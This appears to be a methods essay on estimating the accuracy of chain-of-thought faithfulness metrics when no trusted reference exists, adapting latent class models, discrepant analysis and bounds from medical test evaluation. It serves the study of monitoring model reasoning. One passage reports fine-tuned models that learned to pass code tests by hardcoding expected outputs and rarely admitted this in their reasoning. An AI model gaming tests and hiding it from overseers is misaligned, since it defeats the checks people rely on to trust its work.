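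Young's data suggest that faithfulness measurements have the same problem. The panel method scores Qwen3.5-27B 30.6 points higher than the single model does, and OLMo-3.1-32B 9.1 points lower. If the single model is taken as the standard, the panel's errors can hardly be the same for Qwen and OLMo.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the rate in the labeled sample and uses the judge's verdicts on unlabeled cases only to refine it. Fiedler found that a poor judge degraded its estimates less. However, PPI++ generally needs a labeled sample from each model, so it doesn't reduce labeling the way a shared correction does.

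### Differences of definition

Lee and colleagues want to know what share of answers people would judge correct, so human labels are right by definition, apart from disagreement between people. But faithfulness is a property of the model's decision process, and a human label is only evidence about it. If researchers estimate a metric's accuracy from human labels and then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, they get an estimate of how many explanations the annotators would have called unfaithful.

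For example, suppose that only 10% of explanations are unfaithful and that we use the metric and reference from the first table. The metric flags 18% of explanations, and its apparent sensitivity and specificity at this prevalence are 48% and 88%. The correction then gives 17%, which is exactly the share that the reference labels unfaithful and well above the true 10%.

The same thing happens when two classifiers apply different definitions. For sycophancy hints, the panel method calls 2.8% of chains unfaithful and the single model calls 46.1% unfaithful. If we treat the single model as the reference, the panel method has a sensitivity of 5.8% and a specificity of 99.8%, and correcting its rate for these errors gives 46.1%. If we treat the panel method as the reference instead, correcting the single model's rate gives 2.8%. The correction returns the rate of whichever classifier we chose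 as the reference, so it can't show which rate is right. More data would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

Dentistry offers a close parallel. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* separates three properties of a reference: whether it was obtained independently of the test, how accurate it is, and whether it labels the right thing. Experts' markings of dark areas on X-rays are an adequate reference for software meant to find those areas, but not for software meant to detect the disease, which can be present or absent whatever the image shows.

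Labels for "mentions the hint" can likewise support a claim about how often models mention hints, but not one about how often explanations match the model's reasoning. A chain of thought can mention a hint that had no effect, or leave out one that acted through the reasoning it describes. The single model's standard doesn't settle this, because it is also based on what the text presents as the reason.

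Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, with the exact method behind each figure. A range is more informative than a single number, but it is not a confidence interval for one quantity. The share of chains that match the models' reasoning could lie outside it.

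## Estimating accuracy without a trusted reference

Medicine also has conditions for which no test is definitive, and statisticians have developed several ways to evaluate tests for them. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 189 articles, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209. Some methods require a definitive result for part of the sample, and others require a known error rate for the reference. Researchers studying faithfulness have neither. The remaining methods combine several imperfect tests, or replace accuracy figures with other checks on whether a test's results make sense.

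### Treating the true state as unknown

Suppose three metrics each flag some explanations from the same unlabeled set. A latent class model assumes that each explanation belongs to one of two hidden classes. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce how often each pattern of flags occurs.

This works only if the data contain at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. Three metrics can produce eight patterns of flags and passes. Because the eight counts add up to a known total, only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and each metric's sensitivity and specificity, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. Two metrics give only three independent counts for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can make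 up the difference:

| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two metrics, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two metrics, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three metrics, one population | 7 | 7 |

With two metrics, the share of explanations in population *i* that both metrics flag is

P(both flag) = Se₁·Se₂·πᵢ + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the prevalence in that population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions behind this approach. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must err independently once the true state is fixed.

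If two populations have the same prevalence, the second only repeats the information in the first. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, the researchers had planned to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. The observed prevalences were similar, so they pooled the animals and used outside information about the tests instead.

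FaithCoT-Bench's annotators called chains with wrong answers unfaithful far more often than chains with right answers, so splitting chains by correctness would give two populations with usefully different rates of unfaithfulness for testing faithfulness metrics. But by the same annotators' labels, the language-model judge did much better on right answers than on wrong ones, which violates the assumption of equal accuracy. Using the outputs of two different models as the populations could violate it too.

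### A worked example

Conditional independence makes the three-metric case easy to solve by hand. The covariance of two metrics is the share of explanations that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their results were unrelated. If their only connection is the hidden class, then

covariance = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the two metrics' Youden's indices. The following figures are illustrative. Metrics A, B and C each flag half of the explanations, and the prevalence is 0.5.

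| Pair | Both flag | Expected if unrelated | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 31% | 25% | 0.06 |
| A and C | 28% | 25% | 0.03 |
| B and C | 27% | 25% | 0.02 |

Here π(1 − π) is 0.25, and dividing each covariance by it gives the product of the two metrics' indices, which is 0.24 for A and B, 0.12 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. The square of A's index is 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so A's index is 0.6. B's index is then 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, and C's is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2. Because each metric flags half of the explanations, its sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both are 80% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C.

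We assumed the prevalence here, but a latent class model has to estimate it from how often all three metrics flag the same explanation. With the same flag rates and covariances, that would happen in 18.0% of cases at a prevalence of 50% and 18.5% at 30%. With 1,000 explanations, chance could easily produce a difference that small, so metrics this weak provide little information about the prevalence unless the sample is very large.

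### Which class is the unfaithful one?

The same covariances also fit indices of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. In that case, all three metrics flag faithful explanations more often than unfaithful ones. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two solutions.

Medical researchers usually choose the solution in which the tests are better than guessing, which is reasonable for a test that already works in the laboratory. That assumption is not safe for faithfulness metrics, some of which, such as the step-removal metric in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, may well be reversed.

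If only one metric points the other way, the data can't determine whether that metric or all the others are reversed. For example, covariances of −0.06 between metrics A and B, −0.03 between A and C, and 0.02 between B and C fit indices of −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, B and C, but also 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. Either A is reversed, or B and C are. Assuming that the majority is right would be a mistake if B and C share a fault.

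A few explanations with nearly certain labels would be enough to determine the direction. They could come from a model trained to run a known algorithm, or from chains like the triangle example, where the written steps can't have produced the answer. These explanations don't have to be typical of the rest, but the metrics should have the same direction on both.

### When the metrics share another influence

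A latent class model finds the hidden division that best explains why the metrics agree, which need not be the division between faithful and unfaithful explanations. Suppose metrics A, B and C all respond only to whether the answer is wrong, and half of the answers are wrong. If A flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and B and C are correspondingly weaker, the covariances are exactly those in the worked example. The model again gives A an index of 0.6, but its "unfaithful" class consists of the wrong answers.

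The error can be large. In FaithCoT-Bench, 45% of chains with wrong answers and 14% of chains with right ones are unfaithful. At those rates, A would flag 66% of unfaithful chains and 43% of faithful ones, so its true index for unfaithfulness would be about 0.22. Researchers can check for this error by running the model separately on right and wrong answers, but only for influences they have thought of. Rutjes and colleagues raise the same concern about medicine, where a latent class has no clinical definition, so it can be unclear what the results mean in practice.

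A shared influence can also affect only some of the metrics. In another illustrative case, a filler-token test and two language-model judges all have a true index of 0.4 at a prevalence of 0.5. Without shared errors, every covariance would be 0.04. Suppose that the judges make some of the same mistakes, which raises their covariance to 0.09. The model then gives these estimates:

| Metric | True index | Estimated index |
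|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Judge 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Judge 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The judges appear better because they agree with each other, and the metric that works differently appears worse. In this example, the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.24, the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between different models judging answers.

### Dependence terms and priors

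The obvious fix is to add terms that let particular tests err together. *Comparative analysis of tuberculin and defined antigen skin tests*, which evaluated three tuberculosis tests in buffalo, used a model that can include such terms. But three tests in one population give only as many independent counts as there are basic unknowns, so each extra term needs more data. A fourth metric would give fifteen independent counts for nine basic unknowns.

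A model can have enough counts and still give wrong estimates. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different dependence terms all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are correct. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring dependence can bias both accuracy and prevalence, and recommends choosing the dependence terms in advance, based on how the tests work. For faithfulness metrics, that would mean including terms for errors shared among judges, which read the same text, and among tests that corrupt a chain of thought.

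Bayesian versions of the model add prior distributions, which express what researchers already believe about the unknowns. With priors, the model can produce an estimate even when there are too few counts to determine the unknowns. For example, if researchers use only metrics A and B from the worked example, with a covariance of 0.06, the data fit indices of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 0.8. The choice among them depends on the prior, however many explanations the researchers collect.

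Earlier studies of a medical test can provide an informative prior for its accuracy, but nobody has comparable knowledge about faithfulness metrics, so a prior for a metric's accuracy would mostly reflect opinion. Researchers who use such a prior should show how the results change under other reasonable priors.

Medical researchers can sometimes check latent class models afterwards. Li and Liu (2019), in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, applied several to two tuberculosis tests and compared the results with patients' discharge diagnoses. A similar check for faithfulness metrics would use models with planted causes, where the labels are more certain. If a latent class analysis failed to recover the metrics' accuracy there, we would have little reason to trust it elsewhere.

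### Combining several references

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. For example, researchers could label an explanation unfaithful if either an annotator or a hint check considers it unfaithful, or only if both do. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
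| Either one | 91% | 81% |
| Both | 49% | 99% |

Neither rule is better on both counts, and neither removes all errors, so the choice should depend on the purpose. For instance, the strict rule gives a small set of fairly certain unfaithful cases but leaves many other unfaithful cases in the "faithful" group.

The composite must exclude the metric under test. Otherwise the metric is scored partly against itself, an error that statisticians call incorporation bias. Excluding it may not be enough if the composite still includes a very similar metric, such as a second language-model judge with nearly the same prompt.

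Combining references is also risky when they detect different things, as annotators and hint checks do. The "either" rule would give invented arguments and omitted influences the same label, so a metric that detected one perfectly could still appear mediocre.

A panel of experts can replace the fixed rule, as in FaithCoT-Bench, where annotators discussed their disagreements. Rutjes and colleagues consider panels promising but caution that experts may combine the evidence according to their own concept of the condition. This concern applies to faithfulness because people often disagree about what it means.

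### Re-checking only the disagreements

When a metric and its reference disagree, a researcher may be tempted to re-examine those cases and correct the labels, a practice known in medicine as discrepant analysis. Rutjes and colleagues describe an example in which researchers compared a new chlamydia test with laboratory culture on 324 specimens. The two disagreed on ten specimens, and a third test supported the new test on five of them. Correcting those five labels raised the new test's measured sensitivity from 87.0% to 92.3% and its specificity from 97.7% to 99.0%.

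But this procedure can never lower either figure, because it rechecks only disagreements, which already count as errors by the new test. Cases in which the test and the reference are both wrong still count as successes.

An extreme example shows how large the bias can be. A useless metric flags half of 1,000 explanations at random, and the reference labels 300 of them unfaithful. Sensitivity and specificity are both 50%, and there are 500 disagreements. The researcher settles each disagreement by tossing a coin:

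| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, flagged | 150 | 325 |
| Unfaithful, passed | 150 | 75 |
| Faithful, flagged | 350 | 175 |
| Faithful, passed | 350 | 425 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 81% |
| Specificity | 50% | 71% |

The metric now looks respectable, although neither it nor the coin contains any information about faithfulness.

Re-checking a random sample of the agreements as well can correct the bias, but Rutjes and colleagues say this works only if the second check is nearly perfect. It is simpler to choose cases for review without looking at the metric's results. The discussions among FaithCoT-Bench's annotators don't have this particular bias, because the metrics under test were not used to choose which chains to discuss.

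### Reporting a range

Researchers who don't know how many labels are wrong may still be able to set a limit on the number and report every accuracy figure consistent with it. Rutjes and colleagues describe a comparison of two methods for finding bladder cancer. Doctors took tissue samples only from suspicious areas, so they could have missed some cancers. Schneeweiss and colleagues recalculated sensitivity under assumptions ranging from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. The newer method, which uses fluorescence, was more sensitive under all of these assumptions, with a sensitivity of 78% to 97.5%, compared with at most 53% for ordinary white light.

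The calculation is especially simple for diagnosticity. Correcting one reversed pair changes one result from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. If at most a share *e* of the pairs is reversed, then

observed D − e ≤ true D ≤ observed D + e

This holds however the label errors relate to the metric's errors. It also gives the share of reversed pairs that would be enough to explain away a good score, which is the observed diagnosticity minus 0.5. For the filler-token metric, the scores that Zaman and Srivastava published with in-context editing give these limits:

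| Task and model | Diagnosticity | Reversed pairs needed to bring it down to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck, Gemma | 0.893 | 39% |
| FactCheck, Qwen | 0.828 | 33% |
| Object counting, Qwen | 0.630 | 13% |
| Multi-hop reasoning, Gemma | 0.585 | 9% |
| Analogy, Qwen | 0.561 | 6% |

Reversed labels are therefore unlikely to explain the FactCheck results, where the edits did well on the perplexity check. In the last three rows, a modest number of reversed labels could account for everything above chance. These limits don't cover sampling error or other faults, such as a metric that scores well by detecting agreement with the prompt.

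The possible range for sensitivity can be wide even when few labels are wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 explanations, the metric flagged 223 of the 310 labeled unfaithful, a sensitivity of 72%. If up to 50 labels are wrong, the corrected sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 86%.

### Agreement between unlike methods

Rutjes and colleagues conclude that when no acceptable reference exists, researchers will learn more by validating a test than by continuing to estimate its accuracy. Validation means checking whether the results behave as they should if the test measured what it is supposed to measure. For example, a faithfulness metric should agree with other metrics that work differently, and should not merely track answer correctness or length. Explanations that it passes should also predict the model's answers to new questions better than those it flags.

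Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have little in common. Early answering and filler tokens both remove text and check whether the answer changes, so they may agree because they share a weakness. The unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues changes the model's parameters rather than the text, so its agreement with either of them is more informative.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied agreement between metrics by training models to score well on one metric and then measuring their scores on the others. Their framework, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains of thought for each question and scores them with the chosen metric. It then trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring chain and, in one version, to avoid the lowest-scoring one. They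 used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Trained for | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A test that corrupts the chain | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Tests that corrupt the chain, and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| A test that corrupts the chain | Another such test | 96 of 144 |

Metrics of different kinds tended to improve together. Training models to improve their filler-tokens score raised their unlearning score about 80% as much as training for unlearning directly. Surprisingly, the tests that corrupt the chain of thought were less consistent with one another. Training models to improve their adding-mistakes score lowered their paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases.

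Sun and colleagues suggest this is because only the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer. A model that reacted more strongly to any alteration would improve on the other three tests and get worse on paraphrasing. Their merging experiment fits this explanation. Merging a Llama model trained for early answering with one trained for filler tokens raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, but moved the paraphrasing score further from its ideal value. The merged model depends more on its written reasoning, but the higher score doesn't mean that reasoning is three times as faithful.

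Training may also raise scores for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. On one of the two datasets, accuracy improved in every case, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points. When a model is more confident in its answers, its confidence can drop further when someone removes its reasoning, which would raise several scores at once. Higher confidence can't easily explain the gains on the unlearning test, because that test counts changed answers and confident models should change fewer of them. Training other models on randomly chosen pairs of chains would show how much of the improvement comes from training alone.

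Sun and colleagues also found minimal overlap between the chains that improved most on unlearning and those that improved most on the other tests. Two metrics can therefore rise together on average and still disagree about which explanations are faithful. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), presents the framework as a way to examine the reliability of faithfulness metrics. Sun and colleagues' paper notes that the framework measures agreement between metrics and does not verify that any of them is valid.

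### Groups known to differ

Another way to validate a metric is to compare groups that should differ in faithfulness. If the metric fails to separate them, or ranks them in the wrong order, either the metric or the assumption about the groups is flawed.

Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in this way. Because Qwen's chains acknowledged hints much more often, they expected measures of faithfulness to favor Qwen. The main ones were:

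| Measure | What it captures | Favored the expected model? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | How uncertain the answer is to another model that reads only the chain | Yes |
| Gradient share of the prompt | How much the answer responds to small changes in the prompt | Yes |
| Gradient share of the chain | How much it responds to small changes in the chain | Yes |
| Masking the chain | How much the answer's probabilities shift when the model can't access the chain | No |

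The difference on the masking measure was statistically significant but in the wrong direction. Without this check, a researcher could have used the measure to rank models and got the order backwards. Jia and colleagues conclude that the masking measure is unreliable on its own and rely mainly on the gradient measures.

However, the choice of groups may partly explain this result. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, so I'll answer B" has acknowledged the hint, but blocking its access to the chain would change little because the hint is still in the prompt. Acknowledging a hint and depending on the chain are different properties, and a model can be strong on one and weak on the other.

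With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has a 50% chance of putting them in the expected order, and adding test questions doesn't change that. The models also differ in size and training, so a measure could separate them for many reasons other than faithfulness.

Groups of models trained from the same starting model give a fairer comparison. Jia and colleagues trained copies of Gemma3-4B to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The copies learned to cheat by writing the expected outputs directly into the program. After ordinary training, they almost never mentioned the cheating in their chains of thought. Four modified training methods were designed to make the answer depend less directly on the prompt. Three of them produced copies that mentioned the cheating much more often, and these copies also had a lower gradient share for the prompt than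 copies from ordinary training or the fourth method.

This is stronger evidence for the gradient measure than the comparison of two unrelated models. It is still partly circular, because the training methods aimed to reduce the kind of dependence that the measure detects. Copies that learned in some other way to report their cheating would be a more independent test.

### A protocol for one metric

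Suppose researchers want to evaluate the continuous filler-token metric with labels from editing, hints and human annotators. They usually can't use a latent class model, because it needs several results for the same explanation and the three sources tend to label different explanations. Pooling the labels into a single accuracy figure would also be a mistake. Rutjes and colleagues advise reporting the results for each reference separately. They cite a survey in which 20% of 487 medical studies used different references for different patients, which tends to give higher estimates of accuracy.

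The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the metric.** Choose the formula, the direction and the treatment of ties before looking at any labels.
2. **State what each label means.** An unfaithful explanation cites a fact the model didn't use (editing), omits a known influence (hints), or reads like an invented argument (annotators).
3. **Form matched pairs.** For editing, use two explanations of the same answer. For hints, use two chains that reach the hinted answer to the same question, only one of which mentions the hint. For human labels, use two chains by the same model, in the same subject, that are both right or both wrong.
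4. **Check the labels.** Ask edited models about consequences of the new fact, rerun hinted questions without the hint, and have new annotators label a sample without seeing the correct answers. Drop the pairs that fail, and use the results to set a limit on how many of the remaining pairs are reversed.
5. **Score the metric on each source.** Report the range that the limit allows, along with the scores of simple rivals such as perplexity and chain length.
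6. **Test the likeliest alternative explanation for each result.**

With 400 pairs from each source, the results might look like this. All of the figures are illustrative:

| Labels | Pairs ranked correctly | Reversed pairs, at most | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.68–0.88 |
| Hints | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.42–0.82 |
| Human | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.27–0.57 |

The metric does better than chance on the editing pairs, whichever labels are wrong. The result for hints is inconclusive. On the human labels, the metric seems to be reversed, but label errors could account for that. The ranges for editing and human labels don't overlap, even after adding a sampling error of about 0.05 on each side. Unless the limits are too low, reversed labels can't explain the difference, so the metric must be responding to something that differs between the two sets of pairs.

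The last step is to look for the cause of each result. For editing, the researchers replace the rival explanation with one that also agrees with the prompt, such as "No, Rihanna lives in Oslo". If the score falls from 0.78 to 0.54, the metric was mostly detecting agreement with the prompt. If it stays near 0.78, this is reasonable evidence that the metric can detect a wrongly cited fact. For the human labels, the researchers match the pairs by how well the model answers each question without a chain. A rise from 0.42 to about 0.50 would suggest that differences in question difficulty caused the apparent reversal.

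None of the studies discussed so far scores one metric against all three kinds of label in this way. *Two Regimes* comes closest, with a step-removal metric that was reversed against both human and hint labels. It also cites Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found that related metrics scored below chance against labels built into their experiments. Agreement among three such different kinds of label would normally be strong evidence that these metrics are reversed. But question difficulty may have influenced both the human and the hint labels. Matching questions by difficulty would test whether it explains why those two agree.
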